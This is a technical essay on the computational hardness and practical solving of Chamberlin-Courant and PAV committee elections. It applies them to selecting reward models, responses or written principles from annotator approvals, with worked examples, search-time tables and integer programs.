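| Committee | Annotators with both candidates elected (e) | CC score | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, not neighbours | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Two neighbours | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Three candidates, not all in a row | 1 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Three in a row | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Since r and k are fixed, maximising either score means minimising e. CC and PAV therefore elect the same committees in any election of this form.

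A PAV score of exactly rk requires that no annotator approve two winners. In the graph, this means choosing an independent set of k vertices, with no edge between any two of them. The ring has independent sets of two vertices but none of three, which is why its best three-seat committee scores 5.5 and not 6. Finding a large independent set is NP-hard. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the related example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Finding 300 users who are all strangers to each other, which is an independent set problem, would be just as hard.

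Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2014) settled an open question in *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* by using independent sets to prove that PAV is NP-hard. Their proof also works for irregular graphs. If a vertex has fewer edges than the maximum, they add enough annotators to make up the difference, and each of these approves that vertex's candidate and a dummy candidate whom nobody else approves. All the original candidates then have equally many supporters. Each dummy has only one supporter, so a committee that includes a dummy can't reach the maximum score.

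This argument works only if a second approved winner counts for less than the first. Some Thiele rules give full weight to the first two approved winners and reduce it only from the third. To handle these rules, Sornat and colleagues add a candidate whom everyone approves. That candidate always belongs on the best committee and uses up one of each annotator's full-weight places, so the original argument then applies. With enough such candidates, the proof covers every Thiele rule except plain approval voting.

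PAV results are also hard to audit. Computing a committee's score is easy, but finding out whether a better committee exists is not. Aziz and colleagues adapt their proof to show that it is coNP-hard to decide whether a given committee is the PAV winner. An annotator can prove that a developer's announced committee is wrong by presenting a better one, but there may be no short proof that a committee is right. An auditor can quickly check whether a committee provides EJR+, so a developer who promises only that guarantee is easier to hold to account.

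### Two approvals and three supporters are enough

Independent set and vertex cover stay NP-hard when every vertex has exactly three edges. *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules* (Lassota and Sornat, 2026) notes in its summary of the field that CC and PAV are therefore NP-hard even if every annotator approves exactly two candidates and every candidate has exactly three supporters.

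Reducing either number by one makes the problem easy. If every annotator approves one candidate, counting approvals is enough to find the best committee. If no candidate has more than two supporters, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every Thiele rule. Yang and Wang found one for CC but left some cases of PAV open, which Lassota and Sornat have now settled. Rings of any length are easy because each candidate has only two supporters.

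The best committee is easy to find when each annotator chooses one candidate, as in Community Alignment. If annotators also marked a second acceptable candidate, elections with many candidates would no longer be guaranteed to be easy. Lackner and Skowron report that finding the best Thiele score can be NP-hard even when voters and candidates are points in a plane and voters approve the candidates near them. Annotators' preference profiles with two dimensions could have this form.

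### Does it help to have few seats or few losers?

Developers will usually want only a few reward targets, so an algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in k would be very useful. To rule one out, a reduction has to keep k small whenever the corresponding number in the original problem is small. The reductions above do this because the number of seats equals the number of vertices to choose. Partial vertex cover and independent set are both W[1]-hard in that number, so CC and PAV are W[1]-hard in k, even when every ballot has two names. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a factor of about m^k in the running time seems unavoidable. With 100 candidates, that factor is a million for three seats and 10²⁰ for ten, so a small committee may still be feasible to compute.

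*On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann, 2013) proves an even stronger result for CC with longer ballots, starting from the hitting set problem. In that problem, we are given a family of sets and must decide whether some k elements include at least one from every set. If the elements are candidates and the sets are ballots, this means deciding whether k winners can cover every annotator. Hitting set is W[2]-hard in k, so CC is too. A developer might face this problem before training, for example when checking whether four reward targets can give every annotator something acceptable. No known algorithm solves it for every election without k in the exponent of m.

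Checking whether k winners can cover every annotator is much easier when each ballot names two candidates. If an annotator has no approved winner yet, one of their two candidates must win, so a search can try each in turn and repeat until everyone is covered or the seats run out. This creates at most 2^k cases, or 1,024 for ten seats. The method fails when the committee may leave some annotators uncovered, because the search would also have to decide whom to leave out. The W[1]-hardness proof for short ballots therefore uses *partial* vertex cover.

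CC also lets one target represent far more annotators than another. Monroe's rule, a variant of CC, requires each chosen target to represent roughly the same number of annotators. This would prevent two annotators from steering half of the training, but it does not make the computation easier. Betzler and colleagues prove that Monroe's rule is W[2]-hard in k. They use the same construction but add annotators who approve every candidate, so that they can fill up the groups.

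Developers who want to keep almost all the candidates could search for the few to drop, as when a team with 133 written principles wants to remove ten. Yang and Wang show that CC and PAV are W[1]-hard in the number of losers, m − k, again with two approvals per annotator. For CC, a committee covers everyone exactly when no annotator's two approved candidates are both losers, so the losers must form an independent set. In the ring, {a, c, d} covers everyone because the losers, b and e, are not neighbours. For PAV, Yang and Wang use the related problem of deciding whether removing a given number of vertices from a regular graph can leave at most ℓ edges. By the formula above, this is equivalent to deciding whether a committee can reach a PAV score of at least rk − ℓ/2.

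### The lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out an exact algorithm that takes 2^√m steps for m candidates. With 100 candidates, that is only 1,024 steps, whereas 2^m is more than 10³⁰. To rule out such algorithms, theorists used a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with N variables in 2^(cN) steps. A 3-SAT problem asks whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once, where each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables.

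Sornat and colleagues proved that if ETH holds, no algorithm can find the winners in 2^o(m) or 2^o(n) steps, even ignoring polynomial factors, under CC, PAV or any other Thiele rule except plain approval voting. Here o(m) is any quantity that grows more slowly than m, such as √m. The proof turns a graph with N vertices, each with three edges, into an election with 1.5N annotators and N candidates, plus a fixed number of extra candidates for some rules. Because these numbers grow only in proportion to N, a 2^o(m) algorithm for elections would find independent sets in 2^o(N) steps, which ETH rules out. Trying all subsets of candidates takes about 2^m steps, so the result seemed to show that brute force was close to optimal as the number of candidates grows.

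ETH has turned out to be false. A November 2026 post on *Computational Complexity*, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, refers to an algorithm that refutes it. The proof by Sornat and colleagues is still correct, but its assumption fails, so it no longer rules out 2^o(m) or 2^o(n) algorithms. Their sharper bound for CC, which excluded even 1.99^m steps, relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies ETH and so is also false. Older papers, and some from earlier in 2026, still describe brute force as essentially optimal on these grounds.

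The refutation probably gives faster algorithms for some elections, at least in theory. We can write the question of whether k candidates can cover s annotators as a 3-SAT problem whose size is roughly proportional to the total number of approvals. If ballots are short, a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT therefore gives a subexponential algorithm for CC. This is unlikely to help developers soon, since Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the standard method in practical 3-SAT solvers.

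The W[1]- and W[2]-hardness results still hold, but there is less reason to treat them as barriers. Betzler and colleagues explain that an FPT algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would refute ETH, which used to be a good reason to think that no such algorithm exists. The failure of ETH is not known to imply that W[1]-hard problems have FPT algorithms. The remaining evidence against such algorithms is mostly that many people have looked for one without success.

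### What the hardness results leave open

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for CC and PAV only if P ≠ NP, which is still a conjecture. If P equalled NP, such an algorithm would exist, though it might still be too slow to use. The question was open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he did not expect AI to settle it soon. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers had long seen as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Those proofs do not settle whether CC and PAV can be solved in polynomial time.

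If P ≠ NP, the hardness results imply only that no polynomial-time algorithm works for every election. The reductions build elections from arbitrary graphs, including elections in which no two annotators have the same ballot. Real annotators may fall into a few groups with similar views, and many may submit identical ballots, which could make the search much shorter. The theorems don't show how often hard elections occur in feedback data.

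The results also concern how running time grows with the size of the election, so they don't determine how long any single election of a fixed size will take. Choosing two of four responses is easy whether or not P equals NP. For a pool of several hundred reward models, a developer can't tell from the theory alone whether the computation will take a second or a century.

Lackner and Skowron warn against concluding that NP-hard voting rules are impractical, since people in many fields routinely solve NP-hard problems. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow similarly treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, because modern tools can solve or closely approximate many practical cases. For example, Moondra and colleagues found their smallest set of rankings exactly on a laptop, although covering problems of this kind are NP-hard in general.

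## How large an instance can be solved by search or integer programming?

The most direct way to find the exact winners is to score every possible committee and keep the best. The running time depends mostly on the number of committees, which is "m choose k" for m candidates and k seats. This stays manageable when k is small. If any number of candidates can win, a program may have to go through all 2^m subsets, which is only possible when m is small.

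### Trying every committee

Suppose there are 3,000 annotators. A program can store each candidate's approvals as a row of 3,000 bits, with a 1 for each annotator who approves. A processor handles 64 bits at once, so it gets through a row in 47 steps. The program builds committees one member at a time, so when it tries a fifth member, it already has a row marking everyone who approves at least one of the first four. To get the CC score, it merges the fifth member's row with that one and counts the 1s, which takes about 100 steps. PAV takes about 500 steps because the program has to count the fifth member's supporters separately according to how many of the first four they approve. At a billion steps per second, one processor core can score about 10 million committees per second under CC and 2 million under PAV.

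| Candidates | Seats | Committees | Time for CC | Time for PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4,845 | under 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 8 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5 billion | 4 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 | 8 trillion | 10 days | 48 days |

These are rough estimates, and a good programmer could probably beat them. A careless program that looked for all five members on all 3,000 ballots would be much slower, because each committee would take 15,000 steps. The PAV election with 100 candidates would then take 19 minutes, and the one with 1,000 candidates almost four years. Different cores can score different committees, so with 64 cores the CC election with 1,000 candidates would take less than four hours and the PAV election about 18 hours.

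The number of candidates affects the running time much more than the number of annotators does. With five seats, doubling the candidates multiplies the number of possible committees by more than 32, while doubling the annotators only doubles the time per committee.

The 2^m count applies when the number of winners isn't fixed. In participatory budgeting, for example, residents vote on public projects, and the city funds a set that fits its budget. Neoh, Chooi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting*, found the best CC outcomes for 338 such elections, with at most 13 projects and 10,000 voters each. Thirteen projects have only 8,192 subsets, which a computer can check almost instantly. At 10 million subsets per second, 30 candidates would take about two minutes, 40 would take 30 hours, and 50 would take three and a half years. Developers would face this count if their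 reward targets took different amounts of computing to train and had to fit a computing budget.

### Why a few seats are easy despite the hardness results

The W[1]- and W[2]-hardness results concern how the exponent of m grows with k, so elections with three to five seats can still be easy to solve. If k is always 5, the exponent is at most 5.

With a pool of 389 reward models, the number of rankings that Moondra and colleagues fitted, running time grows quickly as the exponent increases. The times are for CC with 3,000 annotators on one core.

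| Seats | Committees | Time for CC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.7 million | 1 second |
| 4 | 939 million | 94 seconds |
| 5 | 72 billion | 2 hours |
| 6 | 4.6 trillion | 5 days |
| 8 | 12,000 trillion | 38 years |

Exhaustive search therefore becomes impractical between five and eight seats. Developers may well want that many, since the gains from adding reward models tapered off at around six in experiments by Halpern and colleagues.

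For very small committees, an FPT algorithm could be slower than exhaustive search. If its running time were 2^(2^k) times the input size, the first factor would be 4.3 billion at k = 5 seats, while exhaustive search on 100 candidates scores 75 million committees.

### The integer program for Thiele rules

For larger committees, people usually write the election as an integer program (ILP) and give it to a general-purpose solver. The standard program has two kinds of variables, which can only be 0 or 1. For each candidate c, x(c) is 1 if c gets a seat. For each annotator i and each number t from 1 to k, y(i,t) is 1 if the annotator approves at least t committee members. As before, wₜ is the rule's weight for the t-th approved member. Avramidis and colleagues give the program in this form, which they take from a 2018 paper by Dominik Peters:

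maximise Σᵢ Σₜ wₜ · y(i,t)

subject to:

Σ x(c) over all candidates c = k

Σ x(c) over the candidates c in Aᵢ = Σₜ y(i,t), for every annotator i

x(c) and y(i,t) are 0 or 1

The line to maximise is the committee's score. The first constraint fills exactly k seats.

The left side of the second constraint counts the winners on annotator i's ballot, and the right side counts how many of the annotator's y variables are 1. If the ballot includes two winners, exactly two of the y variables must be 1. The constraint doesn't specify which two, but choosing y(i,1) and y(i,2) is always optimal because the weights never increase. The program would not work for a rule that gave more weight to the second approved member than to the first, because the solver could then count the second weight for an annotator with only one approved winner.

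With 3,000 annotators, 100 candidates and five seats, the program has 100 x variables and 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 y variables, or 15,100 in total. It has 3,001 constraints, one for the committee size and one per annotator. The solver only has to search over the 100 x variables, because once those are whole numbers, the best values for the y variables follow automatically.

CC needs a smaller program because only the first approved winner counts. Each annotator gets a single variable y(i), which is 1 if the committee covers them:

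maximise Σᵢ y(i)

subject to:

Σ x(c) over all candidates c = k

y(i) ≤ Σ x(c) over the candidates c in Aᵢ, for every annotator i

x(c) and y(i) are 0 or 1

If no winner is on the ballot, the right side of the second constraint is 0, so y(i) must be 0. If at least one winner is on the ballot, y(i) can be 1, and the solver sets it to 1 because that raises the score. For the same election, this program has 3,100 variables.

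### How a solver avoids checking every committee

Letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives the program's LP relaxation, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Its solution may not be a real committee, because it may give a candidate half a seat. But the relaxation also allows every real committee, so no committee can score higher than the relaxation's best value.

For example, suppose six annotators vote on six candidates for three seats. Three annotators approve {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} respectively, and the other three approve {d, e}, {e, f} and {d, f}. The LP relaxation of CC can give every candidate half a seat. Each annotator then has two approved halves, which count as full coverage, so the relaxation's score is 6. A real committee, such as {a, b, d}, can cover at most five annotators, because fully covering each group of three takes two seats.

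Solvers close this gap with a method called branch and bound. They pick a candidate with a fractional seat, say a, and split the problem into two cases:

- If a wins, the relaxation's best score is 5.5. The solver can reach it by giving half a seat each to b, d, e and f.
- If a loses, the best score is also 5.5. Here b and c have three quarters of a seat each, and d, e and f have half a seat each.

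A real committee covers a whole number of annotators, so neither case can contain one that covers more than five. Once the solver has found {a, b, d}, it can stop without checking all 20 committees, because it has proved that none is better. In larger elections, it keeps splitting the cases that could still contain a better committee and discards the rest.

The running time therefore depends on how quickly the solver can discard cases. It can discard many of them early if the relaxation's score is close to the best score an actual committee can achieve. Sometimes the relaxation has a whole-number solution from the start, for example when annotators or candidates can be suitably arranged on a line. In the worst case, the solver has to split the problem an exponential number of times.

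A solver that runs out of time can still report the best committee it has found and an upper bound on the score of any committee. If that committee scores 4,000 and the bound is 4,020, the developer knows that its score is within 0.5 per cent of the optimum. The bound also makes the result easier to audit.

Developers who want an exact winner may need to change the solver's settings. By default, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX stop when the best committee's score is within about 0.01 per cent of the upper bound on the best possible score. For a PAV score of 4,000, that is 0.4 points, but with five seats two committees' scores can differ by as little as 1/60 of a point. The default is less of a problem for CC, because its scores are whole numbers. With 3,000 annotators, 0.01 per cent is at most 0.3 points, and a better committee would score at least one point more.

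### Merging ballots and removing candidates

Developers can often make the election smaller before they solve it. With four responses to a prompt, for example, they can merge the ballots of annotators who approved the same responses and weight each merged ballot by the number of annotators who submitted it. This also speeds up exhaustive search.

How much this helps depends on how many different ballots people submit. *Using Database Dependencies to Constrain Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2025) includes data from Glasgow's 2007 council elections, where each of the 21 wards had between 5,199 and 12,744 voters. The researchers counted each voter's top three candidates as approved. No ward had more than 13 candidates, so at most 377 different non-empty ballots were possible in each. But with 100 candidates and long ballots, nearly every annotator's ballot could be different.

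Short ballots also allow a smaller program. An annotator who approves two candidates can have at most two approved winners, so they need only two y variables, however many seats there are. If all 3,000 annotators approve two candidates each, the PAV program for 100 candidates shrinks to 6,100 variables. *Using Database Dependencies to Constrain Approval-Based Committee Voting* applies the same idea to a different integer program.

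It is also sometimes safe to remove candidates. One candidate dominates another if it has all of the other's supporters and at least one more. Lassota and Sornat prove that under every Thiele rule, some winning committee includes every candidate that dominates one of its members. Replacing a member with an excluded candidate that dominates it never reduces any annotator's number of approved winners. Under PAV, this swap always raises the score because the extra supporters each gain an approved winner.

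For CC, this means only undominated candidates matter, because a dominated candidate adds no coverage once the candidate that dominates it has a seat. If there are fewer undominated candidates than seats, electing all of them covers everyone who can be covered, and the remaining seats can go to anyone.

The best committee under PAV may still include a dominated candidate. In the earlier example, six of nine annotators approved {a, b}, two approved {c} and one approved {d}. Suppose one of the six approves only a instead. Then a dominates b, but PAV still elects {a, b}, which scores 6 + 5/2 = 8.5, while {a, c} scores 8. Removing b beforehand would give the second seat to c.

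The solver can safely remove a candidate under PAV if at least k others dominate it. A committee that included that candidate would have only k − 1 other members, so it would leave out at least one of the dominating candidates. Lassota and Sornat state a similar result in terms of levels. Level 1 contains the undominated candidates, level 2 contains those that only level 1 candidates dominate, and so on. The solver needs to consider only the first k levels.

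A solver can also use dominance without removing anyone. If a dominates b, the developer can add the constraint x(b) ≤ x(a), which lets b win only if a does. The solver can then rule out b whenever it considers a case in which a loses.

Candidates with exactly the same supporters don't dominate each other, so developers need a separate step to handle them. *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (Boehmer, Glessen and Peters, 2025) groups such candidates together when searching for committees that provide JR or EJR+. For CC, one candidate from each group is enough. For PAV, the integer program can use a single variable for the number of seats each group receives. Without grouping, a solver may waste time comparing committees that differ only in which paraphrase of the same principle they include.

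Dominance is probably rare in large feedback datasets. Even if b is clearly weaker than a, a doesn't dominate b if just one annotator out of 3,000 approves b but not a. When each annotator picks just one response, no two candidates share a supporter, so the only dominated candidates are those that nobody picked. Still, a computer can check all pairs among 100 candidates in about a millisecond.

Removing dominated candidates is not safe when candidates have different costs. Neoh and colleagues point out that a dominated project may be the only one a city can afford. Similarly, a developer with a fixed amount of compute might have to choose a reward target that needs less compute to train, even if another target has more supporters.

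### Measured solver times

Integer programming was slow in early tests. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice* (2013) describes tests of the free solver GLPK on a 1.46 GHz Pentium. For Monroe's rule, with nine seats, 30 candidates and 200 voters, no run finished within a day. The times for CC also grew exponentially with the number of voters, and the researchers concluded that the method had very limited practical use. An election of that size has only 14 million possible committees, so exhaustive search for CC would now take a few seconds.

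Commercial solvers on newer machines do much better. *How to Sample Approval Elections?* (2022) reports Gurobi's running times for PAV with 1,000 voters. On 44 real participatory budgeting elections, each reduced to 50 randomly selected candidates, Gurobi found the winners in less than a second on a single 2.7 GHz core. It was just as fast with 100 candidates on two types of artificial elections, one where voters approve the candidates near them on a line or in a plane, and one where voters often copy earlier ballots. The paper's other measurements use ten-seat committees. There are 17 trillion ways to choose ten of 100 candidates, and trying them all would take about two months on one core.

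The slowest election took 25 minutes on 13 cores. In that election, each voter approved each candidate independently with a probability of 30 per cent. Random ballots are probably hard because many committees have almost the same score, so the solver can discard few cases early. Some elections with two opposing camps of voters were also slow. Approvals from polarised annotators may therefore be slow to aggregate, especially if the candidates within each camp are nearly interchangeable.

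In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) timed Harmonic Borda, a version of PAV for ranked ballots, on 480 artificial elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. A ranking of 100 candidates has the same effect as 99 approval ballots (one for the top candidate, one for the top two, and so on up to the top 99), so each election is equivalent to a PAV election with 9,900 ballots. CPLEX, on a single thread of a 2.7 GHz processor, took less than two seconds for the easiest election and five hours for the hardest.

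| How the researchers generated the rankings | Average time |
|---|---|
| Voters and candidates on a line | 12 seconds |
| Voters and candidates in a square | 21 seconds |
| Voters and candidates in a 20-dimensional cube | 12 seconds |
| Completely random rankings | 2.6 minutes |
| Voters and candidates on a sphere in four dimensions | 27 minutes |

More dimensions don't necessarily make an election harder, since the 20-dimensional cube was as fast as the line. The sphere was probably slow because every position on its surface is equally good, whereas candidates near the middle of a cube appeal to many voters, which helps the solver rule out the others. Solving times for the sphere had a standard deviation of more than an hour, so a developer couldn't rely on the average. The paper also compares quick methods for CC with the exact optimum on the same set of elections, but gives no solver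 times for CC.

*Using Database Dependencies to Constrain Approval-Based Committee Voting* contains the tests that most resemble annotator feedback. One of its datasets consists of film ratings, which the researchers converted to approvals by counting every rating above 4 out of 5 as an approval. The dataset has 100 films and 107,733 users with at least one approval, and the standard committee has ten seats. Using Gurobi on a large server, the researchers found that CC was typically 5 to 100 times faster than PAV, with the Glasgow elections at the low end of that range and the films at the high end. They suggest that CC is faster because each voter can contribute only two different scores, 0 and 1, while PAV allows more.

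With the films, Gurobi was slowest at 20 to 30 seats and faster at 50, so adding seats did not always increase the running time. Extra conditions, such as requiring at least one film in French, usually had little effect on it. Developers could therefore probably add their own conditions, such as requiring at least one reward target from a particular language group, without slowing the solver much. However, the paper reports only one run per setting, so small differences could be due to chance.

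These times may overstate the difficulty of PAV. Unlike the program above, the one the researchers used has a large constant that switches constraints on and off. Such programs tend to have weak LP relaxations, so solvers have to split the problem into more cases. In one example, 3,000 voters elected five of the 100 films under PAV. At this size, the standard program has 15,100 variables, and exhaustive search would take less than a minute.

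None of these tests used feedback on a language model. Boehmer and colleagues note that there is little real data on approval-based committee elections, so they also use data from participatory budgeting. A developer may have to run a solver on their own data to find out how long it takes.

### Which of the four set-ups are within reach?

The sizes in the table are the largest from the earlier overview of the four set-ups. The search times are adjusted for the number of annotators and again assume one core and a billion steps per second.

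| Candidates | n, m, k | Search, CC | Search, PAV | Variables in the PAV program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, human votes | 5,000, 4, 2 | instant | instant | 10,004, or 34 after merging ballots |
| Responses, simulated votes | 1,000, 100, 3 | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | 3,100 |
| Reward models or policies | 3,603, 389, 4 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 14,801 |
| Written principles | 2,000, 133, 10 | 8 months | 7 years | 20,133 |
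| Annotators' profiles | 3,603, 3,603, 8 | billions of years | billions of years | 32,427 |

Exhaustive search is fast enough to run an election of responses every time a user sends a prompt, even with 100 responses and 1,000 simulated users, so these elections don't need a solver. Generating the responses and simulating the votes would take much longer than counting the votes.

For four reward models, exhaustive search is also enough, since this election happens only once per training run. Even if developers treated each of the 89,193 votes in the Arena data as a separate voter, the CC search would take less than an hour and the PAV search about three hours. With six or more seats, a solver would be better, like the one Moondra and colleagues used for their related problem.

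Exhaustive search on one core is too slow for choosing ten written principles, but the problem is close in size to the PAV elections that Gurobi solved in between one second and 25 minutes. It has more candidates than those elections and up to twice as many voters, so the worst case could take longer. A developer who can wait a day will probably get an exact answer, unless people's approvals are close to random.

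Annotators' profiles are the only set-up where it is unclear whether an exact solution is practical. The solver would search over 3,603 candidate variables instead of 100. If each ballot has 181 names, as in the earlier example, the constraints would contain about 650,000 approvals. The hotel reviews in *Using Database Dependencies to Constrain Approval-Based Committee Voting* come closest in size, with 1,851 hotels and 14,137 users. But users approved only the hotels they had given the top rating, so those ballots were probably much shorter.

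CC is more likely than PAV to be solved exactly here, with 7,206 variables and a simpler score. The solving time would also depend on how the profiles are distributed. If most annotators are near a common centre, the election may be easy despite its size, as it was for the cubes. If they are spread out evenly with no centre, the results for the sphere suggest that even 100 candidates can take hours. Developers could reduce the number of candidates by allowing only 200 of the profiles to win while still counting everyone's votes. The solver could find the best committee among those 200, but a better committee might include profiles they left out.

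## Do few annotators, short ballots or a sparse approval graph help?

Exhaustive search is slow with many candidates and more than a handful of seats, but an election may be simple in other ways. It may have few annotators, many identical ballots, short ballots, or a sparse approval graph, which links each annotator to the candidates they approve. Researchers have found FPT algorithms for several of these cases, but most of the quantities involved are large in feedback data. The main exception is the number of different ballots, which is sometimes small enough to make CC easy for any number of seats.

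### Few annotators or few different ballots

With few annotators, a program can track which annotators approve of at least one winner instead of comparing committees. Yang and Wang show that for CC with n annotators, this takes at most 2^(cn) steps for some constant c, ignoring polynomial factors. An older algorithm needed about n^n steps. For ten annotators, n^n is ten billion, while 2^(cn) is 1,024 if c = 1.

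Once the program has merged identical ballots, the number of different ballots, t, can take the place of n. The program can then work out the fewest seats needed to cover each set of ballots:

1. Make a table with an entry for each of the 2^t sets of ballots. Enter 0 for the empty set and infinity for the rest.
2. Take the candidates one at a time. For each set in the table, add the ballots that approve the candidate. If one more seat than the old set's entry is less than the new set's entry, lower the new set's entry to that number.
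3. Among the sets with an entry of at most k, choose the one that represents the most annotators.

In the example with nine annotators, six approve {a, b}, two approve {c} and one approves {d}, so t is 3. Leaving out the empty set, the finished table is:

| Ballots covered | Fewest seats | Annotators covered |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1 | 6 |
| {c} | 1 | 2 |
| {d} | 1 | 1 |
| {a, b} and {c} | 2 | 8 |
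| {a, b} and {d} | 2 | 7 |
| {c} and {d} | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 9 |

With two seats, the best committee covers eight annotators, as before. The same table also gives the best results for one and three seats, so a developer can see how much each extra reward target would add. To recover the winners, the program only has to record which candidate last lowered each entry.

The method takes about m × 2^t steps. With 20 different ballots and 100 candidates, that is about 10⁸ steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps per second. An exhaustive search for the best ten of the 100 candidates would compare 17 trillion committees.

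For PAV, the program has to count the approved winners on each ballot, from 0 to k, instead of just checking whether there is one, so its table has up to (k + 1)^t entries. It also has to use each candidate only once, because electing the same candidate twice would add to the PAV score. The times below are for 100 candidates and, for PAV, ten seats. The CC times don't depend on the number of seats.

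| Different ballots (t) | Time for CC | Time for PAV |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | instant | 16 milliseconds |
| 10 | instant | 43 minutes |
| 15 | 3 milliseconds | 13 years |
| 20 | 0.1 seconds | 2 million years |
| 30 | 2 minutes | far longer |
| 40 | 31 hours | far longer |

Memory also becomes a problem. At one byte per entry, the CC table takes about a megabyte for 20 ballots and a terabyte for 40.

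It is unclear whether CC can be solved in far fewer than 2^n steps. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* reports that even 1.99^n steps would be too few if the Set Cover Conjecture holds. The conjecture is that a similar limit applies to covering n elements with as few sets as possible, and it rests largely on the failure to find faster algorithms.

### The integer program for PAV with few annotators

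Yang and Wang prove that PAV is FPT in n alone, which the PAV table doesn't establish because it grows with the number of seats. Their integer program groups candidates with exactly the same supporters into one type. The score depends only on how many candidates of each type win, and with n annotators there are at most 2^n types, however many candidates there are.

For each set U of annotators, let x(U) be the number of winners whose supporters are exactly the people in U. Let zᵢ be the number of winners that annotator i approves. The program is:

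maximise Σᵢ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/zᵢ)

subject to:

Σ x(U) over all sets U = k

zᵢ = Σ x(U) over the sets U that contain i, for every annotator i

x(U) is a whole number from 0 to the number of candidates of that type

Each further winner adds less to the score than the one before, so the score isn't linear in zᵢ. Integer programming methods can still handle such diminishing returns, with a running time that is FPT in the number of variables. Merging identical ballots makes the program's size depend on t instead of n.

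In the nine-annotator example, a and b are of the same type, so the only decisions in the program are how many seats to give that type and whether to elect c and d. As before, giving that type both seats is best.

The guaranteed running time is double exponential, roughly 2^(2^O(n)) for n annotators. With five annotators, the program has up to 37 variables, 32 for the types and five for the annotators. Yang and Wang's method has a bound of about q^(2.5q) steps for q variables, or about 10^145 here. A solver would probably finish such a small program immediately, so the bound is a poor guide to practical speed. The bound also allows for far more types than most elections contain. With 100 candidates there are at most 100 types, even with 3,000 annotators.

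Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Algorithms for Finding a Collective Set of Items*, give a simpler method for elections with few annotators and few seats. It numbers the seats and tries every possible guess of how each annotator would rank the seats' eventual winners. Under a fixed guess, a candidate's value in a given seat doesn't depend on who else wins, so a standard matching algorithm can assign candidates to seats. A wrong guess never overstates a committee's score, because it gives some of the larger weights to candidates the annotator likes less, so the best result over all guesses is correct.

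This method also works on ratings, so developers wouldn't need to choose an approval threshold. But it requires (k!)^n guesses. With ten annotators, that is 1,024 for two seats and 60 million for three. Exhaustive search also works on ratings and would usually be faster, since 100 responses allow only 161,700 committees of three.

### How many different ballots do annotators submit?

When people vote on four responses to a prompt, computing the CC table is instant, but so is comparing the six possible committees of two. These elections have both few annotators and few candidates because human judgements are expensive.

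A small jury of models could vote on many more responses. In Freedman's pipeline, for example, personalised reward models vote on candidate responses. If 20 such models approved or rejected 1,000 responses, the CC table would take about one second for any number of seats. Conitzer and colleagues mention a reversed arrangement, in which written principles vote on responses. This case is also suitable, because a constitution of 20 principles would produce at most 20 different ballots.

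Elections held once per training run usually have too many different ballots for the CC table. In the Thai survey that Kagrecha and colleagues used, 39 people rated 1,020 items. If each person's ballot were different, computing the table would take about six and a half days and 550 gigabytes of memory. A determined developer could do this, although an integer programming solver would probably be faster. With 1,500 or more annotators and over 100 candidates, nearly every ballot may be different.

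Merging identical ballots helps more with the Arena votes, but not enough. The rankings that Moondra and colleagues fitted predict a vote's outcome from only the two language models compared, so any two votes in which the same model beat the same opponent have identical ballots. With 52 models there are 52 × 51 = 2,652 pairs of winner and loser, so the 89,193 votes reduce to at most 2,652 different ballots. This makes the integer program much smaller, but 2^2,652 steps are still too many to run.

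Developers could lower t by giving each group a single ballot. PLURAL has 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, so one ballot per country would make t equal to 20. But someone would have to decide which candidates each country approves, and dissenters within a country would lose their votes, much as they do with an averaged reward.

### Why a low total score is not a useful shortcut

Another possible parameter is the total score s that the committee must reach, which for CC is the number of annotators it must cover. Yang and Wang point out that an existing algorithm for a covering problem solves CC in 2^O(s) steps, ignoring polynomial factors, even if there are many more than s annotators.

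The table for different ballots helps explain the idea. Suppose a program has to check whether k winners can cover ten annotators out of 1,500. It gives each annotator one of ten colours at random and fills in the table as if all annotators of the same colour shared a single ballot. A candidate covers a colour if at least one annotator of that colour approves it. If some k candidates cover all ten colours, they have at least ten supporters between them.

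The program can miss a good committee if two of the ten annotators the committee covers have the same colour. The chance that all ten have different colours is 10!/10^10, or about 1 in 2,800, so the program has to repeat the process with new colours. About e^s repetitions, where e is about 2.718, are enough to find an existing solution with a probability of at least 63 per cent, which takes about (2e)^s steps in total. More repetitions raise the probability, and replacing the random colourings with a systematic list makes the method exact. Computer scientists call this technique colour-coding.

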